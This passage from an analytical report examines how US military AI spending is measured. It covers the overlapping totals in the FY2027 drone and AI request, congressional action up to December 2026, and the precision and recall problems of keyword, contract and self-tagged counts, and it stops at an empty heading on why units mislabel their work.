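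I would use the middle total for most questions about AI competition. Computing power is one of the main things a military needs to train and run large models, and the Pentagon says these centres are for AI. A total without them would miss the largest AI purchase in the request. The $102.5 billion figure is useful for studying the shift to drone warfare, but it is a poor measure of AI because it includes $31.3 billion for purchases and counter-drone defence at full price, and $17.9 billion for logistics and personnel.

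All three percentages exaggerate the share because they divide a multi-year sum by one year's budget. The overview calls Drone Dominance a "multi-year investment", yet the whole $53.6 billion falls in the 2027 request. Hurst said that one attraction of reconciliation money was greater freedom over when to obligate it. Spread evenly over four years, the $53.6 billion would come to $13.4 billion a year, which coincidentally equals the 2026 request for autonomous systems, but the Pentagon has not published such a schedule.

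### What the package leaves out

The three totals cover only one section of the mandatory request. They leave out AI money in the $1.1 trillion ordinary budget, which would normally fund the Pentagon's routine AI work. Adding the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in 2025 would raise the strict total to $9.2 billion. The omitted amount could be much larger, since neither the 2025 figure nor its scope is reliable.

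Other sections of the mandatory request also contain money for autonomy. The ships section includes $50 million for a medium-sized uncrewed vessel. The munitions section combines what the Department of War calls "advanced autonomous munitions systems" with ordinary missiles. The industrial section includes $34.6 million to develop common parts for uncrewed systems and a $1 billion fund that may invest in AI hardware companies, among many other things. Except perhaps for the munitions, these sums are small next to $102.5 billion, but an uncrewed ship has more to do with autonomy than leased storage does. The Pentagon drew up its sections to present a budget to Congress, and they don't follow a consistent definition of autonomy.

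### The same money in several headlines

Press coverage of the 2027 request cited at least four heavily overlapping figures: $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy, about $75 billion for drones, nearly $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), and $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal".

The DAWG dates from 2025 and took over Replicator, a programme begun under President Biden to acquire thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Hurst described the DAWG to reporters as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software for coordinating them, and said the armed services would carry out many of the programmes themselves. So a large DAWG budget would not all go to the DAWG's own staff and projects.

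Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that the DAWG requested $54.6 billion, with $1 billion in the ordinary budget and $53.6 billion that depended on reconciliation. The $53.6 billion is the same money as the Drone Dominance funding, because all of Drone Dominance is in the DAWG's R&D line.

The group had received $225.9 million for 2026, which makes the request an increase of 24,070 per cent. That percentage is correct but nearly useless as a measure of growth, because the Pentagon already funded much of what Drone Dominance would buy, such as drones and defences against them, through other lines in 2026. DefenseScoop gives that year's requests as $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone capabilities, or $16.5 billion together. The roughly $75 billion for 2027 is about four and a half times that amount.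 Even this comparison is rough, because the 2027 total also includes logistics and munitions.

Hurst gave the $75 billion in two parts, which add up to $74.6 billion. The first was $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", which is Drone Dominance again. The second was $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technologies and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Hurst mentioned counter-drone technology only in the second part, but the overview shows another $14.4 billion for it in the first, so a full count of counter-drone money has to include both.

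The overview does not use the name "AI Arsenal", but it does include the amount. Its $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure consists of $12.3 billion and $4.2 billion for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, and $29.5 billion for equipment under the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The $29.5 billion exactly matches the figure reported for the "Arsenal", which is therefore almost certainly part of the $46.0 billion and not an addition to it. The money is in the budget line "Major Equipment, OSD", which also contains the $1 billion investment fund.

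| Reported figure ($ billion) | How it breaks down |
|---|---|
| DAWG, 54.6 | 53.6 Drone Dominance + 1.0 ordinary budget |
| Drone total, 74.6 | 53.6 Drone Dominance + 21.0 other drone, counter-drone and munitions money |
| Technology and autonomy package, 102.5 | 53.6 Drone Dominance + 46.0 AI infrastructure + 2.9 other AI |
| "AI Arsenal", 29.5 | Part of the 46.0 for AI infrastructure |

Counting each amount once, the four headline figures cover about $124 billion. The exact total depends on whether the $21 billion already includes the DAWG's ordinary $1 billion. Adding the four figures together gives about $261 billion, which counts Drone Dominance three times and the "AI Arsenal" twice.

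### What Congress had done by early December 2026

None of the $102.5 billion had become law by 8 December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year it was meant for.

Reconciliation had made little progress. In July, House Republicans proposed a plan with $60 billion for defence, rather than the $350 billion the administration wanted. As Mesa reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (2026), the House adopted the budget resolution containing the plan by two votes, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterm elections. A budget resolution allows Congress to take up a reconciliation bill but provides no money itself. The $60 billion would barely cover Drone Dominance, leaving little for computing centres, missiles or barracks.

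Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still asking for "$350 billion at a minimum" before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, arrived in January. But Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen". According to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), Rogers thought that any smaller bill would have to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. That would put AI behind more urgent spending.

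The Senate Appropriations Committee instead moved some of the one-off requests into the ordinary budget. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, describes a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion, including almost $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory spending. Most of the $69 billion seems to have gone to missiles, the Golden Dome missile shield and F-35 fighters, leaving little for a $46.0 billion computing programme.

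The committee's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG and $2 billion for a joint task force on drone defence. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the DAWG would get about $4 billion. That is 93 per cent less than the Pentagon asked for but roughly 18 times what the group had in 2026. The committee also spread its drone money across the armed services, so the DAWG's own budget line may not include everything the bill provides.

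The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to any use of one-off money to fund core priorities. It argues that companies won't invest in new production without steady orders, and calls the administration's plan to start multi-year missile contracts with one-time funds "at best, a contradiction in terms". It also says that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after that law passed. The complaint is about missiles as much as drones, but such delays also matter for measuring AI spending. If Congress had granted the full $102.5 billion, a count based on obligations could have shown much less than that in 2027 and the rest in later years.

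The committee's bill was still a proposal. House appropriators had released their own version, worth about $1 trillion, in June, as Insinna (2026) reported in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, and the two chambers had not agreed on a final law. The government was running on a stopgap that lasted until 11 December, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). On 8 December House appropriators proposed extending it to 19 March 2027, nearly halfway through the fiscal year. Their proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would provide full-year money for military construction, veterans and Congress, but not for the main defence budget. Stopgaps normally keep programmes close to the previous year's funding level, but the Senate committee points out that they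 do not extend programmes paid for by reconciliation.

Congress was also working on the annual defence authorisation act, which recommends funding levels but doesn't supply the money. The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text, and the House released its own text the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) gives the authorised total as $1.141 trillion, which is close to the administration's ordinary request for national defence and far short of the full $1.5 trillion. Even if the act passed immediately, the DAWG would still need an appropriation before it could spend any of the increase. The last full-year amount it had received was the $225.9 million for 2026.

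## Counting AI by searching budget documents and contracts

The Pentagon does not list the programmes included in its AI totals, so several market-research firms and think tanks have calculated their own totals. They search budget documents or contract records for terms such as "machine learning" and add up the money attached to every match. Anyone with the same documents and search terms can repeat such a keyword count, which is not possible with the official totals. But keyword counts can be far higher than the official figure, in one case more than eleven times as high, and they also differ from one another.

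### From a list of words to a total

The analyst first chooses search terms. Cornillie's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* used five: artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, neural network and predictive analytics. Cornillie worked for Bloomberg Government, a subscription service for data on US budgets and contracts. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of civilian grant announcements, took its terms from the definitions in two White House memos on AI. Using official definitions makes the list easier to defend but ties the count to one government's vocabulary.

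A search for the letters "ai" would flag much of any defence budget, because they occur in "aircraft", "training", "repair" and "maintenance". *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, matches "AI" only in capitals to exclude words like "Shanghai" and "Chairman". Some false matches still get through, because "ML" can mean megalitres, an LLM is also a law degree, and military writers use "AI" for air interdiction (attacking enemy forces from the air before they reach the battle).

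The analyst then runs the search on the programme descriptions in a budget, or on the short descriptions in contract records, and adds up the value of every matching entry. The total usually includes the full value of each entry, because the documents rarely give a separate price for the AI.

The last step is to remove duplicates. A programme may match three different search words, appear in two documents, or come back every year under almost the same name. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) took 7,187 Pentagon calls for research proposals and grouped titles that differed by only a few characters. Many of the groups were one call re-issued with a new year in its title. They did this to follow programmes over time, but the same technique would stop a budget analyst from counting one programme twice.

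A small invented budget shows what can go wrong even when every step is done properly.

| Programme | Cost | AI inside it | Does the description mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-recognition software | $20 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Surveillance drone | $300 million | $15 million | Yes |
| Radar repairs | $80 million | None | Yes, in a standard paragraph about priorities |
| Missile with "automatic target recognition" | $50 million | $25 million | No |

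The search flags the first three programmes and gives a total of $400 million, but the AI in the budget costs $60 million. Most of the error comes from the drone's airframe and the radar repairs, which the count includes in full. The search also misses the missile's $25 million of AI, which is too small to offset the overcount.

### Counts of the Pentagon's budget

Cornillie's five search terms matched 346 of the 6,664 research activities in the 2020 request, and those 346 were worth $4.0 billion. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" nearly doubled the total, to more than $7.9 billion across 678 activities.

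Bloomberg Government repeated the exercise for 2021 with more than a dozen search terms. It identified 305 activities, worth $5.0 billion, among the 7,057 lines in the research budget. The *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), from Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, published this count next to the Pentagon's own figure of $841 million, which is about a sixth as large. The report warns that a project that uses AI for drones may also include the drones' hardware, while the AI software is a much smaller part of the cost.

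The 25% increase from $4.0 billion to $5.0 billion may not reflect real growth in AI spending, because the word list changed between the two counts. The number of matching activities fell from 346 to 305, while their average size grew from about $12 million to about $16 million. AI projects may have become larger, or AI may have begun to appear in the descriptions of larger projects that are mostly about something else.

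The widest gap between a keyword count and an official figure is for 2025. The market-research firm Deltek searched the research and procurement requests and found $20.9 billion for programmes related to AI and machine learning, while the Pentagon's own total was $1.8 billion. Most of the difference arises because Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) counts the whole of any programme that uses AI "in part or in total", as the budget data doesn't separate the technologies inside each programme. Deltek's inclusion of procurement matters much less, since $19.8 billion of the $20.9 billion is research money.

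If the two totals covered the same programmes, AI would be about 9 per cent of those programmes' cost. That average is plausible for a list that includes robotics and missile-defence projects, but nobody can check it without the Pentagon's own list.

Deltek's total also changed for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. It was $2.4 billion lower for 2025 than for 2023, even though more programmes matched. A few big programmes had shrunk, including the Army's missile-defence integration work and an Air Force project on aerospace vehicles, and Deltek notes that many of these seem to contain other technologies. The 2023 figure is also what Congress enacted, while the 2025 figure is a request. Between 2024 and 2025, Deltek's total rose by only $25 million and the official total was flat, although the two totals differ more than elevenfold.

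The nearest thing to an outside count for 2026 covers only information technology. Joshua Isler, an analyst at the technology distributor immixGroup, examined the armed services' IT budgets in *DOD's $66B IT budget pivots to AI and efficiency* (2026). Requested AI spending rose by $507 million in the Army (38.3 per cent), $308 million in the Navy (22.7 per cent) and $415 million in the Air Force (21.7 per cent). These figures imply that the three services' IT budgets included about $4.6 billion for AI in 2025 and $5.8 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is two and a half times the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon reported for AI across the whole department. The article does not explain how a system qualifies as AI, so the difference may be due entirely to different definitions.

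The same article counts about $2.5 billion for AI in the 2025 reconciliation law. The largest item is $1 billion for munitions supply, including automated munitions factories. Automated production lines can run on fixed procedures without machine learning, and excluding this item would reduce the AI total to about $1.5 billion. The article counts autonomy separately, at $9.8 billion, more than half of it to expand the Navy's fleet of uncrewed vessels.

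*A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (Isler, 2026) puts AI in the Pentagon's 2027 request at $58.5 billion. This includes the one-off request of $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $6.8 billion for integrating commercial and in-house AI, and $2.2 billion for AI research and development. Isler counts a further $63 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems, most of it for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A single category for AI and autonomy would total roughly $121 billion.

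| Budget year | What the analyst counted | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Research, five AI terms | 1.4 |
| 2020 | Research, the same five terms | 4.0 |
| 2020 | Research, the five terms plus "autonomy" and "autonomous" | 7.9 |
| 2021 | Research, more than a dozen terms | 5.0 |
| 2025 | Research and procurement, full value of any programme using AI | 20.9 |
| 2027 | AI programmes, including $46 billion of computing infrastructure | 58.5 |

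These numbers do not show a trend, because only the first two come from searching the same part of the budget for the same words. Without computing infrastructure, the 2027 count is $12.5 billion, 40 per cent below Deltek's $20.9 billion for 2025, but this does not mean that military AI spending fell by that much. Deltek could have settled whether it fell by repeating its own search, but Deltek's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) is mostly about civilian agencies and gives no new defence total.

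### Counts of contracts

Budget documents record plans. Contract records come closer to actual spending, because they include obligations.

The best-known contract series comes from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Its researchers collected every federal contract whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and published the results in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The latest report, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), found 1,743 new contracts, on which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion. The contracts' potential value, the sum of their ceilings, was $91.8 billion, of which the Pentagon accounted for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 per cent.

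| | 2022 batch | 2024 batch | 2026 batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts dated | Oct 2016 to Jan 2022 | Jan 2022 to Sept 2023 | Sept 2023 to Mar 2026 |
| Approximate months | 63 | 20 | 30 |
| Number of contracts | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
| Obligated | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.56 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Obligated as a share of potential | 74% | 15% | 8% |
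| Obligated per month | $4 million | $34 million | $240 million |

The fall in the sixth row, from 74 per cent to 8 per cent, matters most for anyone quoting these figures. Potential value was a fair guide to the money committed in the first batch, but by the third it was almost 13 times the amount committed.

The 2024 batch, for example, included 226 contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each, according to *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024). Agencies had not obligated any money on these 251 contracts, but their ceilings total $4.14 billion, or about 91 per cent of the batch's potential value. Larson and colleagues think officials set the contracts up at the largest amount they were allowed to sign for so that they could place orders later. The ceilings can reasonably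 be seen as a sign of interest in AI, but they aren't spending, and some of the contracts may never lead to an order.

The military share also depends on whether contracts are measured by their ceilings. The Pentagon had 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts in the latest batch, or 76 per cent, but 98.9 per cent of the potential value. Denford and colleagues write that defence has turned all other agencies into "a rounding error". That may be true of ceilings, but the published totals don't show what share of the $7.2 billion in obligations was military.

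### Testing the growth rates

Between Denford and colleagues' last two batches, obligations per month rose about sevenfold, from $34 million to $240 million. They report growth of 966 per cent, to almost 11 times the earlier level, but that figure compares totals, and the 2026 batch covers about 30 months while the 2024 batch covers only about 20. Potential value rose about 13-fold per month, compared with twentyfold in the raw totals.

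The adjustment also changes the trend. Per month, the increase was about eightfold between the first two batches and sevenfold between the last two, so growth was very fast throughout and, if anything, slowed a little. In the raw totals, where the first batch covers more than five years, growth instead speeds up sharply, from 2.6-fold to almost 11-fold.

Even the sevenfold figure is uncertain, because Larson and colleagues, who published the 2024 batch, dated it differently, as covering the single year to August 2023. Spread over those 12 months, its obligations average $56 million a month, which makes the later rise only about fourfold.

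The 2024 figures are also hard to reconcile. If the 251 contracts without obligations have ceilings of $4.14 billion, the ceilings of the other contracts in the batch can total only about $0.42 billion. Yet the reported obligations are $675 million, and an agency shouldn't commit more to a contract than its ceiling. The $675 million may be a running total that includes the first batch's $261 million. New obligations would then be $414 million, just under the remaining ceilings. On that reading, monthly obligations would rise nearly 12-fold from the 2024 batch to the 2026 batch if the 2024 batch covers 20 months, or sevenfold, as before, if it covers 12.

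The number of defence contracts supports the same conclusion. Both later reports give the Pentagon 657 contracts for 2024, although the second batch has only 489 contracts in total. The 657 makes sense as a running total of defence contracts in the first two batches, which together have 961 contracts. Subtracting the 254 defence contracts in the first batch leaves 403 new ones, or 82 per cent of the second batch. If 657 is a running total, it covers seven years of contracts, while the 1,319 it apparently rose to covers only two and a half.

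The baseline for measuring growth has also changed. The first report, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, counted 663 contracts and over $1 billion in expenditure. The later reports restate the same batch as 472 contracts with a potential value of $355 million, which makes all later growth look faster. Nearly a quarter of the original 663 contracts had no dollar value in the records.

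Some of the early contracts may not be for AI. AI Solutions had the most contracts in the first batch, with 56 from NASA and 10 from the Pentagon, followed by AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. If a contract description includes the supplier's name, a search for "AI" will match it whatever the company sells. AI Signal Research was also the largest vendor by potential value in the first batch and won no new contracts in the second, so such false matches could affect the trend as well as the level.

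### Other contract counts

Bloomberg Government's contract figures are much higher than Brookings' for the same period. Bloomberg Government used a model with over 100 AI-related terms and the government's product and service codes, and counted $1.8 billion of federal AI contract spending in fiscal year 2020 alone, including $1.4 billion by the Pentagon. Brookings searched for two terms and found $261 million of obligations over more than five years. The AI Index cautions that the longer list may overcount AI spending, because companies can add fashionable words to proposals that contain little AI.

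Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) later used a stricter count. It includes only money obligated after AI first appears in an award's records, because a contract may run for years before anyone adds AI work to it, and a simple search counts the earlier payments as well. It also corrects for money that agencies withdrew afterwards. The total for 2024 is $810 million, covering ordinary contracts and "other transactions", a more flexible type of agreement that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The Pentagon's share was 74.1 per cent, or about $600 million.

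For 2020, the cumulative totals in the same report imply about $470 million of AI contracts, roughly a quarter of Bloomberg Government's $1.8 billion. The index has also revised its figure for US contracts in 2023, from $831 million in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) to about $640 million implied by the 2026 edition's totals. The revision is larger than most countries' yearly change in military spending, and it could arise without any change in the actual contracts.

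The AI Index's rule is the best of the three for studying trends, because it doesn't count older payments on a contract as AI spending when the AI work came later. But the rule only determines when to start counting, so once AI appears in a contract's records, all later obligations count in full, including any part that pays for vehicles or staff.

The method works less well outside the United States. Stanford HAI found that European long-term purchasing agreements usually record only a maximum value, often without complete dates, so it presents its European totals separately. Britain's figure of $1.6 billion for 2013 to 2024 is mostly a sum of these maximum values and covers the whole public sector. Comparing it with American obligations would exaggerate Britain's spending by an unknown amount.

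### Correcting a count for its mistakes

Librarians and computer scientists judge a search by two measures. Precision is the share of what the search returned that is correct. Recall is the share of everything correct that the search managed to return. For spending, both need to be in money:

- precision = AI spending inside the flagged entries ÷ total value of the flagged entries
- recall = AI spending inside the flagged entries ÷ all AI spending

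With both, an analyst can correct the total:

true value = flagged value × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the flagged total by precision removes the money that isn't for AI, and dividing the result by recall adds back the AI spending that the search missed. Suppose a search flags $20 billion, with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.6. The flagged programmes contain 20 × 0.3 = $6 billion of AI spending. Since this is only 60 per cent of all AI spending, the true total is 6 ÷ 0.6 = $10 billion.

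The result depends heavily on precision and recall, which are hard to find. With the same $20 billion and the same recall, a precision of 0.1 gives $3.3 billion and a precision of 0.5 gives $16.7 billion. Applied to Deltek's $20.9 billion, the formula gives the official $1.8 billion only if precision is about 9 per cent of recall, such as a precision of about 0.05 with a recall of 0.6. Deltek, Bloomberg Government and Brookings published neither number with their counts, so readers cannot make the correction themselves.

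Researchers in other fields have measured precision by checking matches by hand. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) searched American companies' annual filings, found over 110,000 matches and checked a random sample of 385. Only two did not refer to AI, which gives a precision above 99 per cent. Bateyko and Levy found a much lower precision when they read 633 grant announcements containing an AI term and kept 407, or 64 per cent. They excluded, for example, announcements where the term appeared only in a standard appendix or described somebody else's use of AI.

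The gap comes mostly from what each study counted as a correct match. In the first, the words only had to refer to AI, while in the second, AI had to be part of the grant's purpose. Neither study applied the stricter test of how much of the money went to AI. In the invented budget at the start of this section, two of the three flagged programmes contain AI, so precision by number of programmes is 67 per cent. By value it is 35 ÷ 400, or less than 9 per cent, because the expensive drone is nearly all hardware. A defence analyst who adjusted a spending total using a precision figure from text searches would reduce it by far too little.

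To measure precision in money, someone has to read the flagged entries and estimate the AI share of each. The most expensive entries deserve the most attention. In Isler's count for 2027, the $46 billion for computing makes up 79 per cent of the total, so the decision about that item affects the total more than any other.

Recall is harder to measure because the analyst has to look for AI in entries the search did not flag. Bloomberg Government's 2021 search left about 6,750 research lines unflagged. If one in fifty of those contained AI, the search missed about 135, but a random sample of 200 would include only about four of them, too few to estimate what all the missed lines cost. An analyst can find more by sampling more heavily where AI is likely, such as in projects on sensors or navigation, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

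### Old work under a new name

The words that officials use change with fashion and with the priorities of whoever approves the money, so the error in measured spending varies from year to year. This distorts estimates of growth as well as estimates of the level of spending.

Cornillie found that the same five terms matched 123 activities worth $1.4 billion in the 2019 budget and 346 worth $4.0 billion in the 2020 budget. Spending on AI seemed to have nearly tripled in a year. New activities made up 92 of the 346 and accounted for about $1.0 billion of the increase. The other $1.6 billion came from activities that already existed.

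Cornillie then compared the descriptions of the 254 older activities in the two budgets. More than 70 had no recognisable AI component in the 2019 request but used AI terms in the 2020 one. At least 131 of the 254 must have gained a keyword, however, because only 123 activities had matched the search in 2019. Some of these had presumably done AI work all along but described it in other words.

New wording doesn't prove exaggeration, because some offices may really have added machine learning to an existing data tool, as Cornillie points out. Even then, the count rises by the full cost of the tool, not just the cost of the addition. Any keyword series could include the comparison with little effort, by following a fixed set of programmes for two years and reporting separately how much growth comes from new programmes, larger budgets and new wording.

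The same drift appears in calls for academic research. Widder and colleagues followed three Pentagon research programmes in broad areas such as engineering and social science, and found that the calls increasingly combined AI with other fields, especially after 2021. A materials scientist might now mention machine learning because it is an ordinary laboratory tool, and a keyword search cannot distinguish that from a project to build AI.

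The effect on growth rates can be large. If a flagged total doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion while precision falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and recall stays the same, true spending on AI has not changed.

### AI that the search cannot see

Budget documents may also mention AI less often over time. Isler found fewer direct references to AI in the 2027 request than in earlier years, and expects that $58.5 billion understates AI investment because many programmes use AI without naming it. Such references are likely to become less common as the technology becomes routine, just as budget documents rarely mention that a system uses a database. If recall falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while precision and the flagged total stay the same, true spending has risen by half, but the count shows no growth.

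Running costs are also easy to miss. A GAO report, as summarised by Deltek, warns that agencies may underestimate the cost of AI by leaving out cloud services or computing power. The armed services may also buy AI by the unit, as they would electricity. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to test contracts for metered services, in which a supplier may combine software, equipment, data and labour, then bill for actual use. The contract record might mention only "cloud services", even if a large part of the bill is for running a language model.

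Short descriptions make AI spending even harder to count. Bateyko and Levy compared full grant announcements with the summaries and spending records for the same programmes, and found AI in the announcements that the shorter records did not mention. Defence contract records have similar weaknesses. Mishra and colleagues report that Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned at the Stanford workshop on measuring AI that US spending data is often missing or mislabelled and contains little description. He advised researchers to check several sources against each other. For example, an analyst could compare a programme's budget description, call for bids and contract, and count the programme if any of the three shows that it involves AI.

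None of these checks can be applied to classified work. Bloomberg Government's contract total covers only unclassified contracts, and a search of a public budget can find a secret programme only if the programme's title contains a search term, as with the $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" in the 2027 request. Scaling up the public total to allow for secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because AI could make up 1 per cent of the public budget but 5 per cent of the secret one, or almost none of it. A programme that became classified partway through the years being compared would also look like a cut in AI spending.

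### Language models as readers

A language model can read a whole programme description and judge whether the work involves AI, whatever words the writer used. A current model can handle the roughly 7,000 lines in the research part of a Pentagon budget, which would take a person a very long time to read.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compared the two approaches on scientific papers. The keyword search flagged 10,946 papers as AI-related. The language model classified 8,692 of them as AI-related but not the other 2,254, and it identified another 5,312 that the keyword search missed. If the model's answers were all correct, the keyword search had a precision of 79 per cent and a recall of 62 per cent. Applying the correction formula to papers instead of dollars gives 10,946 × 0.79 ÷ 0.62, or about 14,000, which is the number the model identified.

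This result is encouraging, but the comparison favoured the model in two ways. It treated the model's answers as correct, so every disagreement counted as an error by the keyword search. The model also had the full text, while the keyword search covered only titles, abstracts and authors' keywords. Some of the model's advantage must come from this extra text, which it would not have when classifying one-line contract descriptions.

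A cheaper design is to search for keywords first and then check the matches more closely. *The AI Risk Observatory* uses a long list of terms to select passages, then a second stage to discard those where the term has no AI meaning, such as mentions of law degrees. This raises precision at little cost, but it can't improve recall, because the second stage only checks passages that the first stage selected. Much of the AI in defence budgets may go unnamed, so it would be better to run the model on every line.

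The model would still only classify each programme as AI or not, and most of the error in a count like Deltek's comes from how much of a programme's cost is counted once it has been classified as AI. A model could also be asked to estimate the share of the cost that is for AI. The estimate might be good where the description prices each task separately, but where it gives a single price for a drone and its software, the estimate would be a guess, as a human analyst's would be.

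*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* suggests a more modest use. It had the model sort AI papers into those that develop AI and those that only use it. In a defence budget, the same split would separate a project to build a better target-recognition program from a logistics office that uses a commercial chatbot, without needing any prices. Whoever runs the count should keep the model and its instructions fixed for the whole series, or re-run the earlier years whenever either changes. Otherwise a new version of the model could produce the same false growth as a longer list of words. People should also check a sample of its answers every year, including both accepted and rejected programmes, to estimate its precision and recall.

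## Having armed forces label their own AI spending

Tagging is the practice of having the office that runs a military programme record what share of its spending goes to AI. The office has the contracts and invoices, while an outside analyst with only a short description of a drone programme, for example, must guess the share. If every office followed the same rule, a ministry could add up the tagged spending and publish a total.

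Unlike a keyword count, a tag attached to an accounting code can in principle follow the money from request to outlay, so a ministry could report AI spending at every stage under the same definition. Officials with clearance could also tag secret programmes and release only the total. The United States has been working towards a system like this since 2021 but has published little as a result.

### The inventory of 685 projects

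In December 2020 Congress gave the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center 120 days to list every AI activity with its budget line and its current and planned funding. Congress was concerned about poor coordination between AI programmes. The centre delivered a first inventory in April 2021. According to GAO, the inventory had 685 entries, of which 602 were funded from the R&D account and 83 from procurement.

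The inventory did not include a dollar total. The centre told Congress that it couldn't produce one because the budget papers have no separate line for AI and don't show how much of a project's cost is for AI. The centre left out all classified work and everything funded through operations and maintenance, including its own operating budget, because its software could not read those budget papers. Officials could not estimate how many projects were missing.

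GAO found that only 135 of the 685 entries the centre later listed, about a fifth, had appeared in the AI reports that units already submit for the yearly IT budget. At least some of the gap exists because the reporting rules exempt technology embedded in weapon systems, on the grounds that it is hard to identify in the budget.

The centre planned to use a new database tool to add the missing categories and the funding data. But its contractor's schedule ran only to December 2021, and it listed delivery dates but not the length of each task. In March 2022 GAO recommended a roadmap covering all the steps needed to produce both the inventory and the budget data.

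GAO has since closed that recommendation as implemented. After an executive order on AI in October 2023, the White House budget office asked the Pentagon for a plan to capture its AI investments, and the Pentagon's reply included a roadmap with milestones and durations. But GAO had asked only for a plan, so the closure doesn't show that anyone carried it out. The president revoked the executive order in January 2025. GAO's update of August 2026 mentions neither a finished inventory nor a spending total. Officials still hadn't finished guidance on which offices are responsible for what in AI, and expected to complete it by April 2027.

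The Pentagon is also exempt from a rule that requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI. When GAO sought examples of military AI purchases for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials let its staff review a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. That is far fewer than 685, but the two lists may count different things.

Making the list compulsory might not help much. In 2023, twenty civilian agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, by GAO's count, but only five gave complete information for every use, FedScoop reported.

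### What the services reported for 2025

The best self-reported figure comes from another part of the Pentagon, the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. In 2022 it named 14 "critical technology areas", and the military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) tell it how much research money they put into each. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) shows that for fiscal year 2025 the departments reported $2,062 million for "Trusted Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy", about 15 per cent of the $14.0 billion total for all 14 areas. Only hypersonics (very fast missiles and aircraft) received more, at $2,613 million.

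| Department | AI projects in the 2021 inventory | AI and autonomy research money, 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, with Space Force | 80 | 645 |
| Army | 232 | 637 |
| Navy, with Marine Corps | 248 | 780 |
| Other Pentagon bodies | 125 | Not covered |

The columns come from different years and cover different accounts, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Still, the Army had nearly three times as many projects as the Air Force in 2021 but reported slightly less money in 2025, which suggests that project counts are a poor guide to spending.

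The $2,062 million covers only science and technology, the first three of the seven stages in the R&D account. It leaves out later prototypes, procurement, running costs and the Pentagon's separate research agencies. Yet it exceeds the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested that year for AI across the whole department. The larger figure includes autonomy, which probably explains some of the difference, and Congress may have added money to the request. The two figures may also use different definitions of AI.

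The data may also be incomplete. One official estimated that the research office's data cover only 70 to 80 per cent of the departments' technology projects. If the same share of AI projects were missing, and those projects were of average size, the true amount would be between $2.6 billion and $2.9 billion. The missing projects could easily be smaller than average, though, because large ones are harder to overlook.

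The departments and the research office disagree about the cause. Research officials told GAO that the departments respond slowly and don't seem to have a full view of their own projects. Air Force officials replied that the research office already receives more data than it has the staff to analyse.

The office has begun a pilot that extracts the figures from the departments' budget submissions instead of asking the departments for them. One unsolved problem is how to classify work that fits more than one area. A project to run target-recognition software on a new kind of processor could belong under AI, advanced computing or microelectronics. Counting it in all three would inflate the total across areas, while counting it in only one would understate the other two.

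The 2025 data contain a possible example. The Air Force reported $1,282 million for "Advanced Computing and Software" and the Navy reported nothing. The Navy probably did some software research that year but put it under other headings, and AI may have been one of them. If so, the Navy's lead over the other departments in AI may come partly from how it categorises its spending.

A longer series may not be possible. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, notes that the Pentagon has since consolidated the 14 areas into six, so later figures for AI may not cover the same work.

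### Why units mislabel their own work

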